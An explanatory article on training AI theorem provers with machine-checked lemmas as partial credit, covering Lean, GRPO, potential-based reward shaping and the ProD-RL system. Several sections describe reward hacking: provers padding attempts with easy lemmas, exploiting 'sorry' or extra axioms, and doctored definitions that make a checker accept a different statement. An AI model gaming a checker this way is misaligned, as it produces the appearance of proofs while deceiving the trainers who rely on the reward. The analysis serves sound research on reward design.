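# Machine-checked lemmas as partial credit for hard mathematics, and how they can be exploited

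## Formal proofs, lemmas and training by reward

Machine-checked partial credit is a method of training AI systems to prove theorems. A system earns reward for complete proofs and also for lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a proof, provided that a proof-checking program accepts them. The method rewards lemmas because training by reward requires some successes, and on hard mathematics a system rewarded only for complete proofs may never earn any reward during training.

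The checking program is a proof assistant. People, and now AI models, use it to write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and it checks every step. Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are well-known examples, and much of the recent work on AI provers uses another, Lean.

### What Lean checks

A Lean theorem and its proof can be as short as this:

```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
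  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The top line states that, given two propositions p and q and a proof h that both hold, "q and p" holds. The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that each work on the current goal. `apply And.intro` replaces the goal "q and p" with two smaller goals, q and p. Each `exact` line then closes one of them with the half of h that proves it.

A component called the elaborator runs the tactics and translates the text into a proof term, an expression in Lean's much simpler core language. Here the term is `And.intro h.right h.left`. Lean checks this term, not the tactics themselves. In the core language a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that an expression has the right type. The kernel, a small program at the centre of the system, does only this check. According to Lean's reference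 manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten soundness, because the tactic can at worst produce a bad term, which the kernel rejects. The elaborator also translates the statement of the theorem. As Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes, users can add their own notation and macros, so what reaches the kernel depends on what the file has defined up to that point.

Most proofs build on earlier results. Lean's main mathematical library, mathlib, contains hundreds of thousands of theorems, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis. A new proof can cite any of these theorems by name.

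At the bottom of everything sit axioms, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes equivalent propositions equal, one picks an element out of any non-empty type, and one makes related elements equal when a relation divides a type into classes. Users can declare more, and Lean has no way to check that a new axiom is true or even consistent with the others. An example adapted from Lean's *Axioms* shows how badly that can go:

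```lean
axiom bad : False
theorem two_eq_five : 2 = 5 := bad.elim
```

The kernel accepts this, which is correct under its rules because anything follows from a false assumption. To audit the theorem, one can run `#print axioms two_eq_five`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list would include `bad`.

The placeholder `sorry` works in much the same way. A person who writes `sorry` where a proof should go can carry on with the rest of the file. Lean attaches a warning to the declaration and fills the gap with a special axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything at all. This is a convenience for unfinished work, and a finished proof should not contain it. (Provers under training have found uses for `sorry` and for extra axioms that nobody intended.)

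When Lean's kernel accepts a proof that uses only the three standard axioms, the formal statement follows from the definitions in the file and its imports. Lean's developers distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only whether the proof is valid.

### A theorem in pieces

Here is a small inequality about real numbers, with its proof left open in two places:

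```lean
theorem small_ineq (x y : ℝ) :
    2*x*y + 2*y ≤ x^2 + 2*y^2 + 1 := by
  have h₁ : 2*x*y ≤ x^2 + y^2 := by sorry
  have h₂ : 2*y ≤ y^2 + 1 := by sorry
  linarith
```

Each `have` line states a lemma inside the proof. The last line calls `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, which adds h₁ and h₂ to get the theorem. Lean can check this step before anyone has proved either lemma, which gives a conditional proof that the theorem holds if h₁ and h₂ do. The two lemmas can then be proved separately, and both are easy because h₁ needs only the fact that (x − y)² is not negative, and h₂ the same fact about (y − 1)². Replacing both placeholders with proofs completes the proof of the theorem.

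A decomposition is a set of lemmas together with an argument that they imply the target theorem. AI models can write both decompositions and proofs. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) had a general-purpose language model write decompositions as lists of `have` lines ending in `sorry`, and gave the unproved steps to a smaller model that specialised in proving.

Their appendix contains the model's proof sketch for a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad. Given integers 1 < p < q < r such that (p − 1)(q − 1)(r − 1) divides pqr − 1, the problem asks for a proof that the triple is (2, 4, 8) or (3, 5, 15). The model split it into four lemmas. Three of them, p ≥ 2, q ≥ 3 and r ≥ 4, follow almost at once from the ordering and have proofs of a few lines. The fourth repeats the conclusion of the theorem word for word, so although nothing in the sketch is false,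 all of the difficulty remains in that lemma.

### Reinforcing the attempts that pass

A language model writes a proof as text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and draws each token at random from a probability distribution that its parameters determine. Two runs on the same theorem therefore usually give different attempts. In reinforcement learning, the trainer samples several attempts, has Lean check each one, and adjusts the parameters so that the attempts that passed become more probable. If x is a theorem, y an attempt and r(x, y) its reward, training increases the expected value of r(x, y) over the model's own attempts.

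Tan contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given proof token by token. Fine-tuning provides a signal at every token but requires a proof to copy. Reinforcement learning requires only a checker, and the model may find a proof that looks nothing like a human's. The usual reward is 1 if Lean accepts the complete proof and 0 if it does not, "with no partial credit" in Tan's words.

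The update also needs a baseline, some idea of how well an attempt on this theorem should have gone. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second neural network to predict the eventual reward from a partial attempt, which is difficult when the only reward arrives at the very end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization or GRPO. It samples a group of attempts on the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each attempt gets a score, the advantage:

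advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token in the attempt receives that score. Training then makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a group has 32 attempts and one of them passes. The average reward is 1/32 and the standard deviation about 0.174. The successful attempt has an advantage of about +5.6, and each failure about −0.18, so the update pulls hard toward the one proof that worked. Now suppose all 32 fail. Every reward is 0, the average is 0, and every advantage is 0 as well. As Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, put it in their analysis, the gradient update on that problem is exactly zero. The model has written 32 proofs, Lean has checked them, and the parameters do not move. (The same thing happens when all 32 succeed, though nobody minds that as much.)

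Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GDEPO*, describe GRPO as the de facto standard among leading Lean provers, and note that trainers often discard all-failed groups. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used refinement of GRPO, always filters out problems on which the attempts all pass or all fail, and samples others until the batch is full. This saves computation, but the model still learns nothing from the hard problems that are discarded. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) observes that a fixed group size makes hard problems likely to be discarded. Ren and colleagues restricted the pool beforehand to problems that their model could already sometimes solve, then drew 256 problems per round and made 32 attempts at each.

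GRPO scores each proof relative to the average reward of its group, which complicates adding other rewards to the binary one. Yan and colleagues show that a correct proof can fall below that average, and so get a negative advantage, if it does poorly on an added component such as brevity. They give this as a reason why existing provers have kept to a reward of 0 or 1.

### How rare success stalls training

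If a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that 32 independent attempts all fail is 0.999³², or about 97%. If every problem were this hard, the model would write 8,192 attempted proofs in a round of the size Ren and colleagues used, and about 8 of the 256 groups of 32 would contain a success.

Now suppose the theorem splits into three lemmas, each of which the model proves one time in 10. If the three successes are independent, the chance of proving all three in a single attempt is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000 again, so the theorem is no easier than before. But the chance that all 32 attempts on one lemma fail is 0.9³², or about 3%, so about 97% of the groups on a given lemma contain at least one success.

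| | Whole theorem | One lemma |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Groups of 32 with no success | 96.8% | 3.4% |
| Groups of 32 with at least one | 3.2% | 96.6% |
| Expected attempts until a group has both a success and a failure | 1,000 | about 10 |

The last row uses a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), which gives the expected number as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 for success chance p. With 96 attempts at the whole theorem, the model has about a 9% chance of proving it. If it instead makes 32 attempts at each of the three lemmas, it has about a 90% chance of proving all three, and so the theorem. The gap grows quickly with the number of lemmas. Ten lemmas, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, would take about 100 attempts if proved one at a time, but about ten billion if the model had to prove them all in a single attempt.

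A single reward at the end of an attempt also does not show which steps mattered. This was part of the trouble in a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training models to repair software. Each attempt took roughly ten steps, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model gained no new ability to fix bugs. A long proof with one faulty lemma has the same problem. Its reward is 0, and if another attempt in its group passed, the update makes the sound parts of the proof less likely along with the faulty lemma. Rewarding each lemma separately would avoid this.

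The 1-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, but groups without any success are common in practice. Qu and colleagues ran a model with 4 billion parameters on a standard set of mathematics problems that ask for an answer rather than a formal proof. With 32 attempts at each problem, the model found a correct answer to fewer than half of them.

Another remedy is to sample more. Yan and colleagues keep drawing new groups of attempts on a failed theorem up to a limit, such as three rounds. With groups of 32, three rounds make 96 attempts, which correspond to the 9% chance given above. Sampling more helps on moderately hard theorems but does little for very hard ones. Qu and colleagues tried to make the model's attempts more varied, but this destabilised training and did not make more of the hard problems solvable.

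In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a small model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten arms of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded at the start. Two of the methods they tried score individual steps, which in principle should provide a signal even when every attempt fails, but the success rate stayed at zero with both. These methods score a step by how much it raises the chance of eventual success, which they estimate by letting a model continue from that point. If no continuation ever succeeds, every step scores zero, so the step rewards still depend on the sparse final reward. A checked lemma doesn't depend on final success, since Lean accepts or rejects it whether or not anybody ever proves the theorem.

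### Who supplies the split

The calculation assumed that someone had provided three lemmas, each within reach, that together prove the theorem. Finding such lemmas is often the hard part of a proof, and the Olympiad sketch above shows that a model can produce a formally correct split in which one lemma is almost as hard as the theorem. The success rate would be near 100% for the p ≥ 2 lemma, but for the lemma that repeats the conclusion it would be hardly better than for the original theorem.

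Experiments suggest that the choice of easier practice problems matters a good deal. Prakash and Buvanesh eventually got their model to solve the ten-armed graphs by mixing in graphs with five arms of five nodes. Graphs with two arms of five nodes did not work, because the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. Graphs with five arms of two nodes did not work either, because the model could solve them by look-up. In mathematics, Qu and colleagues found that a model trained on 256 hard problems and 256 easier ones solved fewer of the hard problems than when it trained on the hard ones alone. Showing the model the opening of a human-written solution to the hard problem did help. Together, these results suggest that training on easier problems helps with hard ones when it exercises the skills they need, and otherwise just makes the model better at easy problems.

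Lemmas of the target theorem ought to be a favourable case for partial credit, because their proofs become parts of the final proof rather than merely resembling it. But this holds only for lemmas that the final proof needs, and a kernel check cannot establish that a lemma is needed. The kernel would accept a correct proof of the decisive step, of a trivial fact such as p ≥ 2, or of a true statement with no bearing on the problem. A trainer who rewards each accepted lemma therefore assumes that the count rises because the theorem is closer to being proved, which may not be true.

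## What it means for partial credit to be sound

The word "sound" means different things in writing on proof checking and writing on rewards. A logic is sound if it proves nothing false, and a checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs in that logic. A reward is sound if the behaviour that maximizes it is the behaviour the trainer wants. Partial credit needs all three kinds of soundness, but Lean can supply only the first two.

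Lean's logic consists of its core type theory and the three standard axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so trust in it depends on arguments made in other systems and on long use. The checker is a program that implements this logic, and it may have bugs. Whether the reward is sound is a separate question that depends on what the trainer chooses to reward.

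Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, have Lean score each tactic in a proof, and they describe such feedback as "dense and sound". By sound they mean that Lean accepted the step. One of their examples shows that accepted steps can make no real progress. The first problem of the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns functions f on the integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all a and b. Their model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the nine resulting equations, and then called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. `omega` cannot reason about an unknown function, so it failed, but Lean reported no error before that point. Kim and Yun acknowledge that their scoring penalises the failed call but misses the lack of real progress before it. A trainer who rewarded each accepted fact would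 have rewarded this attempt nine times.

### The argument in five premises

The case for paying for lemmas rests on five premises:

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs.
2. What it checked is the lemma as set, in the context as set.
3. The lemma bears on the target theorem.
4. Credit grows with real progress, and maximising it does not lead away from the target.
5. The formal statements mean what their writers intended.

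If all five hold, a model that earns more credit is getting closer to a proof of the intended theorem, but any one of them can fail while the others hold.

Premise 1 covers both the logic and the checker. If it is false, the model may find a "proof" of a contradiction and reuse it to earn full marks on every problem.

Premise 2 is about the file that reaches the kernel. The file might declare an extra axiom, as in the proof that 2 = 5 above, or redefine a symbol so that the lemma looks the same but is easy to prove. The kernel then works correctly, but the trainer rewards a valid proof of a different statement.

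When premise 5 fails, the Lean file is valid, but someone mistranslated the ordinary mathematics and wrote a different statement from the one they meant. They receive a correct proof of the statement they wrote.

A bug, a doctored file or a mistranslated statement can also spoil a reward for complete proofs. Premises 3 and 4 matter only when a trainer rewards parts of a proof. If premise 3 is false, credit goes to facts such as 2 + 2 = 4, which can be proved whatever the target theorem is.

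Premise 4 can fail even when the other four hold for every lemma. In the 1992 Olympiad problem, p ≥ 2 is relevant to the target, and a proof may well use it, but proving it leaves the problem about as hard as before. A model could also split one useful lemma into ten smaller ones and earn credit for each. What a model will learn to do depends on everything else it could have done with the same attempt, so inspecting lemmas one at a time cannot settle premise 4. A body of theory on this question predates language models.

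### The shaping theorem

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. In a well-known failure, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, since each lap included a stretch towards the goal. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their 1998 report.

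To state the remedy takes a little vocabulary. For a proof, the state s is what the model has written so far, and a step adds the next lemma or tactic. An attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and collects a reward R_i at each step. Its return is the sum

U = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γ^(N−1) R_(N−1)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 they all count equally. A policy is a rule, usually with some randomness in it, for choosing the next step, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

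Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of added reward is always safe. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called the potential. On every step from a state s to a state s′, add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The new reward then has exactly the same optimal policies as the old one. They also proved that any other form of bonus leads, in at least one environment, to a policy that was not optimal before.

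The proof for attempts of finite length is short. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out the total that shaping adds to one attempt:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γ^N Φ(s_N) − γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1))]

The positive term in each bracket cancels the negative term in the next, so the sum telescopes and only the two ends survive:

shaped return = U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

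Every attempt at a given theorem starts from the same state s₀, so Φ(s₀) is the same for all of them. If Φ is also zero in whatever state an attempt ends, shaping subtracts the same constant from the return of every attempt, and so from the expected return of every policy. The ranking of all policies therefore does not change, and, as Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

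The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped returns are 1,000 and 110, so the learner prefers the ending with no reward. Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, even if the same state has a different potential when an attempt passes through it.

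### Twenty easy lemmas

Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for a proof of the target theorem and a bonus of 0.1 for every lemma that Lean accepts along the way. A model that proves the theorem using three lemmas scores 1.3. A model that writes 20 easy lemmas and stops scores 2.0, and even 14 would be enough to beat the proof. The model could in principle do both, but attempts have a length limit, and easy lemmas use it up.

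On a hard theorem, far fewer easy lemmas are enough to earn more than a real attempt at the proof. A model that proves three useful lemmas in every attempt but the theorem only one time in 1,000 earns 0.301 on average, while four easy lemmas earn 0.4. So the incentive to pad is strongest on hard theorems, which are the ones for which trainers want partial credit.

In the shaped version, Φ is 0.1 times the number of lemmas proved so far and drops to zero when the attempt ends, with γ = 1. Each lemma still adds 0.1 when Lean accepts it, but the last step subtracts all the potential the attempt has built up.

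| Attempt | Plain bonus | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Three lemmas, then the theorem | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 1 − 0.3 = 1 |
| 20 easy lemmas, no theorem | 2.0 | 2.0 − 2.0 = 0 |
| Three useful lemmas, no theorem | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |
| Nothing proved | 0 | 0 |

The proof is now the only attempt that earns anything, because the final charge cancels the credit for lemmas. If Φ kept its value at the end, the shaping terms would add up to 0.1 per lemma, the same as the plain bonus.

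A simpler rule, rewarding each lemma only once, would have stopped the bicycle, which collected the same reward on every lap, but a learner could still collect rewards for the 20 easy lemmas if they were all different. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that a one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which attempts a learner prefers.

Language models learn to pad their solutions when steps earn credit. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes training on a reward that was 40% the average score of the steps and 60% a verdict on the whole solution, with another model as the judge. The reward and the number of steps rose together during training. Averaging the scores instead of adding them did not prevent this, perhaps because a few easy correct steps raise an average too. *Stop Summation* (2025) found that a model trained on the sum of the scores drifted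 towards thinking about the problem and away from steps that risked a wrong solution. The judges in these experiments were trained models, which can be mistaken about a step in a way that Lean's kernel should not be. But padding can earn credit even when the judge makes no mistakes, since all 20 of the easy lemmas are true.

### What a failed attempt earns

The drawback of the shaped column is that the attempt with three useful lemmas and the attempt with nothing both end on 0. By the theorem, shaping adds the same total to every attempt from the same starting point, so it cannot add more to a promising failure than to a hopeless one.

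Under GRPO, the shaped reward has no effect. Failed attempts all have the same total reward, so a group without a success still produces no update, and groups with some successes get the same advantages as before. To get a signal from failed attempts under whole-attempt scoring, a trainer has to give some of them a higher total than others, which changes the objective.

Even a small bonus for lemmas can reward a weak prover more for writing easy lemmas than for trying to prove the theorem. Suppose the trainer cuts the bonus to 0.01 and allows at most 20 lemmas per attempt. A failed attempt can then earn at most 0.2, so a perfect prover would always choose the proof. But a weak prover that proves three useful lemmas every time and the theorem with probability p earns 0.03 + p on average, which is less than the 0.2 it could earn from 20 easy lemmas if p is below 17%. Training changes a policy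 in small steps, and for a model that succeeds one time in 1,000, the smallest change that raises its reward is to write more easy lemmas.

GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all four attempts in a group fail, with 0, 1, 2 and 5 lemmas proved. Their advantages are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60 whether the bonus per lemma is 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001, because the bonus appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. When every attempt in a group fails, a tiny bonus therefore affects training as strongly as a real reward would.

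Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this effect in agents trained on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based environment. Success earned 10 points. Wang added a small reward for predicting the next observation correctly, calculated as the change in prediction score from one step to the next, so that it could never add more than 0.1 to an attempt. With this reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the runs collapsed to final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1% at reward weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The agents ended up in situations where they could predict every observation but made no progress on the task. When Wang removed only the division, performance returned to the level of agents without the extra reward.

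Wang's reward resembles potential-based shaping but broke two of the theorem's conditions, because the potential depended on the model's own predictions and did not return to zero at the end of the episode. It was also used for agents in a text game, not provers. But the cancellation is algebraic and would apply to a lemma bonus in the same way.

### Credit for single steps

Shaping does change how credit is spread within an attempt. A failed attempt with three lemmas receives +0.1 as Lean accepts each one and −0.3 when it stops. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* that credits that sum to zero can still produce an update. In their smallest example, an attempt has two tokens with credits +1 and −1, which raise the first token's probability and lower the second's. So a trainer who scores steps separately can update the parameters even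 when every attempt has failed.

Whether they move in a useful direction depends on how credit is assigned to steps. If each step gets only the credit that arrives at that step, training makes lemmas more likely and stopping less likely, and the model returns to padding. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it is about total credit over whole attempts.

The more common method credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. With γ = 1, the shaping terms in this sum again telescope, leaving −Φ(s), where s is the state just before the step. In the failed attempt, the first lemma gets 0, the second −0.1, the third −0.2 and the rest −0.3, so no lemma earns positive credit. Each of these values depends only on what the model had already written, so it is the same for every possible continuation, and its effect cancels over many attempts. For a theorem that the model never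 proves, the shaped updates therefore average zero.

Singh and colleagues ran a small test on problems so hard that in 89% of groups every attempt had the same outcome, nearly always failure. They gave steps credits based on how often the model succeeded when it continued from each point, and made the credits sum to zero within each attempt. Over three runs, accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 percentage points with ordinary GRPO and fell by 1.7 with the step credits added. Three runs are too few to show that the credits did harm, but there was no sign of a benefit.

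Shaping helps a learner more if it keeps estimates of how valuable each state is. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a learner makes the same updates whether the potential is used for shaping or added to its initial estimates, so the potential acts as a head start. In one of the original experiments by Ng and colleagues, which resembles lemma-proving quite closely, an agent on a grid had to pick up numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and its potential rose with each flag. But GRPO, unlike PPO, keeps no estimates of this kind, so shaping can't give it this head start.

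The policy-invariance theorem is about which policy is best in the end, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow. The number of lemmas proved is therefore a doubtful potential, because 20 easy lemmas can add two points of bonus without bringing a proof of the target theorem any closer.

A better potential would be the probability of finishing the proof from the current state, which easy lemmas leave unchanged. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) applied this idea to step rewards for language models, and argued that a step's reward should reflect its effect on the final outcome rather than its mathematical correctness. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) similarly rewards each step by the change in success rate. It does not use the success rate itself, which is never negative and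 so cannot penalise a useless step. But most steps turn out to leave the success rate unchanged, so the reward is sparse again, and the method has to look several steps ahead for a change it can credit to the current step.

Estimating these probabilities also takes a lot of computation. In the main experiments of Singh and colleagues, the continuations took up 91% of all the tokens generated, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended 14.3 points behind one trained with ordinary GRPO using the same total number of tokens. Counting lemmas checked in Lean requires no continuations, but rewarding the count does not create the right incentives. Rewarding the probability does, but on a hard theorem it is close to zero everywhere.

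*Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes while the policy trains, as it would if the trainer kept re-estimating the model's chance of success. However, Grześ cites results that allow the potential to change under mild conditions. A fixed rule such as a lemma count avoids this issue.

Kim and Yun connect the theory to Lean most directly. They take the probability of completing the proof as the ideal potential, and treat their scores for tactics as a coarse approximation to changes in it. A tactic in a successful proof scores 1, an accepted tactic in a failed proof scores −0.05, and a tactic at or after the first error scores −0.1. They show that the scores along any one attempt are differences of some potential, but this would be true of any scores, because they construct the potential backwards from the end of each attempt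 separately. Two attempts that start from the same blank proof but have different total scores need different values of Φ(s₀), whereas the theorem requires a single value. Kim and Yun say that they use shaping to interpret their rewards and claim no guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Lemmas as problems of their own

The theorem compares attempts that start from the same place, which leaves one way to reward a proved lemma when the attempt fails to prove its target theorem. The trainer can make the lemma a separate training problem, with its own statement as the starting point and a reward of 1 for a proof. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024) train a prover this way in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*.

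Attempts at the lemma are then compared only with each other. Twenty easy lemmas cannot outscore a proof of the theorem, because their rewards are no longer added to the same total, and a failed attempt at the theorem still receives no reward. The model also gets a training signal again from any lemma it can prove.

This alone doesn't justify premise 4. The experiments with star-shaped graphs showed that practice on easier problems does not always help with hard ones, and somebody has to choose the lemmas. If the model proposes them and earns credit for each one it proves, it again has an incentive to favour easy lemmas, this time when choosing what to practise on.

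## Paying for lemmas that have been proved

Dong and colleagues named their system ProD-RL, after "Proof Decomposer". The same model proposes and proves the lemmas, so the worry about easy lemmas applies to it. ProD-RL partly solves this problem by using different rules to credit proposals and proofs.

The model is Llemma 7B, a language model for mathematics, which writes proofs for Isabelle. The theorems it tries to prove come from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of Isabelle work. In earlier tests on this archive, provers could cite the lemmas that came before a theorem in the library, including those a human had written just to break up that theorem's proof. Dong and colleagues removed these helper lemmas, so the model had to invent its own, which is harder. A model trained with the helpers proved 39.7% of the test theorems in four attempts when it could see them, and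 35.7% when it could not.

### Proof trees

One theorem in the archive gives the size of a set after adding an element x. The size stays the same if x was already in the set and otherwise goes up by one. The model proposed one lemma for each case and derived the theorem from the two in a single line. ProD-RL treats this conditional proof as a tree, with the theorem at the root and the two lemmas as its children. When the model proves a lemma, it can propose further lemmas, which become that lemma's children, down to a fixed depth.

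A conditional proof is locally correct if Isabelle accepts it on the assumption that the proposed lemmas hold. ProD-RL tests this by putting the lemma statements into the file with `sorry` in place of their proofs and checking the rest. The proof is globally correct if it is locally correct and every lemma below it in the tree also has a locally correct proof. These proofs can come from different attempts, so ProD-RL can combine an attempt that splits the theorem well but fails on a lemma with another that proves that lemma. The finished proof is an ordinary Isabelle file with the lemmas first and the theorem last.

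Local correctness alone is easy to achieve, because the model could propose the theorem itself as its only lemma. ProD-RL discards such proposals and removes any lemma the proof does not need.

### What each proof earns

Every statement in the tree, whether theorem or lemma, earns 1 if its proof is globally correct and 0 otherwise.

This reward does not directly set the size of the update. Dong and colleagues train a second network, the value function V, to predict it. Given a statement, V estimates the chance that the current model can prove it. The main model then trains to reproduce each of its own conditional proofs, with the weight

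w = γ^h × V(l₁) × V(l₂) × … × V(l_k)

where h is the length of the proof, l₁ to l_k are the lemmas it proposes, and γ is about 0.9995. A proof that is not locally correct has a weight of 0.

For a proof of length 200, the length discount γ^h is about 0.90, which is the proof's whole weight if it proposes no lemmas. If it relies on two lemmas that V scores at 0.9 and 0.5, the weight is 0.90 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.41. The weight is the same whether or not the model has proved the lemmas, so ProD-RL can credit a plan whose lemmas are still unproved. Expert iteration, a simpler method in which a model trains on its own finished proofs, would instead give the plan a weight of 1 if both lemmas had proofs and 0 otherwise.

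ProD-RL uses estimates to reduce noise. If the model proves a lemma half the time, a single failure is weak evidence about whether the plan was good. If V is accurate and the lemmas succeed independently, the product of the estimates is the chance that one fresh attempt at each lemma would complete the proof. Isabelle checks that the lemmas imply the theorem, but the credit for the plan also depends on V's estimates of whether they are provable. V is a trained network, and it can be wrong in ways that Isabelle's checker should not be. A false lemma has no proof, so its value should be 0, but V has to learn this from failed attempts. Until it does, the model may earn credit for a plan that nobody can complete.

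Adding easy lemmas can't increase the weight under the product, whereas 20 of them were worth more than a proof under the plain bonus in the previous section. Each additional lemma multiplies the weight by at most 1, and twenty lemmas at 0.99 each reduce it to 82% of what it would have been. A model that writes easy lemmas and stops gets nothing for the theorem, because the proof is not even locally correct.

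The proofs of those easy lemmas still enter the training data as separate examples. Dong and colleagues describe a case from graph theory in which the model had to prove that the shortest path from a vertex to itself has length 0. The model proposed and proved a new lemma, that the shortest path between two vertices is no longer than any other walk between them, but its proof of the theorem contained several mistakes and failed. ProD-RL still trained on the proof of the lemma. Dong and colleagues compare this to hindsight experience replay, an older technique in which an agent that misses its goal learns from the attempt as if the place it reached had been the goal.

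The same reasoning supports every method that trains on proved lemmas. Once a proof assistant has accepted a lemma's proof, it is a correct example of how to prove that lemma, even if the proof of the theorem failed, but it doesn't show that the lemma was worth proposing. In the graph example, ProD-RL reinforced the lemma's proof but not the decision to propose the lemma, because the failed proof containing the proposal had a weight of 0. Easy lemmas can therefore take up a growing share of the training data, but the model gets no direct credit for proposing them unless they lead to a proof of the theorem.

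### Results in Isabelle

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 312,000 examples and then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning on 5,000 theorems each. To encourage exploration, they forced the model to propose lemmas on the half of the theorems where it was most inclined to propose them. They tested it on about 4,300 theorems from parts of the archive that no training file uses, and on about 2,000 that people submitted after April 2023, the cutoff of Llemma's training data. The table shows the share of theorems proved within 16 attempts.

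| Model | Main test set | Later theorems |
|---|---|---|
| No lemma proposals, fine-tuning only | 43.4% | 39.4% |
| No lemma proposals, with reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 37.7% |
| Lemma proposals, fine-tuning only | 40.8% | 36.5% |
| Lemma proposals, with reinforcement learning (ProD-RL) | 45.5% | 39.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the lemma-proposing model's score by 4.7 points on the main test set and 3.0 on the later theorems. It did not help the model that proposed no lemmas. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the new statements that the lemma-proposing model created to practise on. Both models had already studied human proofs of the training theorems, but 37.7% of the lemmas that the lemma-proposing model proved during training were not in the dataset. Some of these were barely new. One restated a lemma from the archive, that a subset is no larger than the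 set containing it, with the hypothesis moved to a separate line. Dong and colleagues say that the proposed lemmas typically involve no complex ideas.

Compared with the best model without lemma proposals (the first row of the table), ProD-RL gains only 2.1 points on the main set and 0.1 on the later theorems, the latter being about two theorems out of 2,000. Learning to propose lemmas initially made the model worse, by 2.6 points on the main set and 2.9 on the later theorems, and reinforcement learning had to make up for this.

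The improvement came mostly from theorems whose human-written proof tree has a depth of two or less. On deeper theorems, both kinds of model did poorly and ProD-RL's advantage was not significant. This is a weak point in the evidence, because partial credit is supposed to help most on hard theorems. ProD-RL also did not help on miniF2F, a benchmark of school competition problems that are quite different from the theorems in the archive. With 64 attempts per problem, it proved 39.3% of the test problems, while the plain fine-tuned model proved 40.6%. The model failed to propose meaningful lemmas on this benchmark. Dong and colleagues suggest this may be because problems at that level rarely need a hierarchy of lemmas.

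### Subgoals as training data

Ren and colleagues' work on DeepSeek-Prover-V2 suggests that a strong enough model can split such problems usefully. They used DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, which wrote out its reasoning about each problem in ordinary language before writing the proof skeleton. A prover with 7 billion parameters then filled the gaps.

Ren and colleagues used the subgoals as practice problems in a curriculum, which gave the prover easier statements than the originals. They also selected problems that the small prover could not solve whole but whose subgoals it had all proved. For each, they combined the complete Lean proof with DeepSeek-V3's informal reasoning and fine-tuned the final model on the result. This "cold start" data gave the model worked examples of hard problems before reinforcement learning began.

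During reinforcement learning, the main reward was binary and depended on the whole proof, so a failed attempt received no reward for any lemmas it had proved. Ren and colleagues added a consistency reward in the early stages because the model's final proofs tended to depart from its own plan. This reward favoured proofs that kept all the planned lemmas, but it did not measure how much of the theorem the model had proved.

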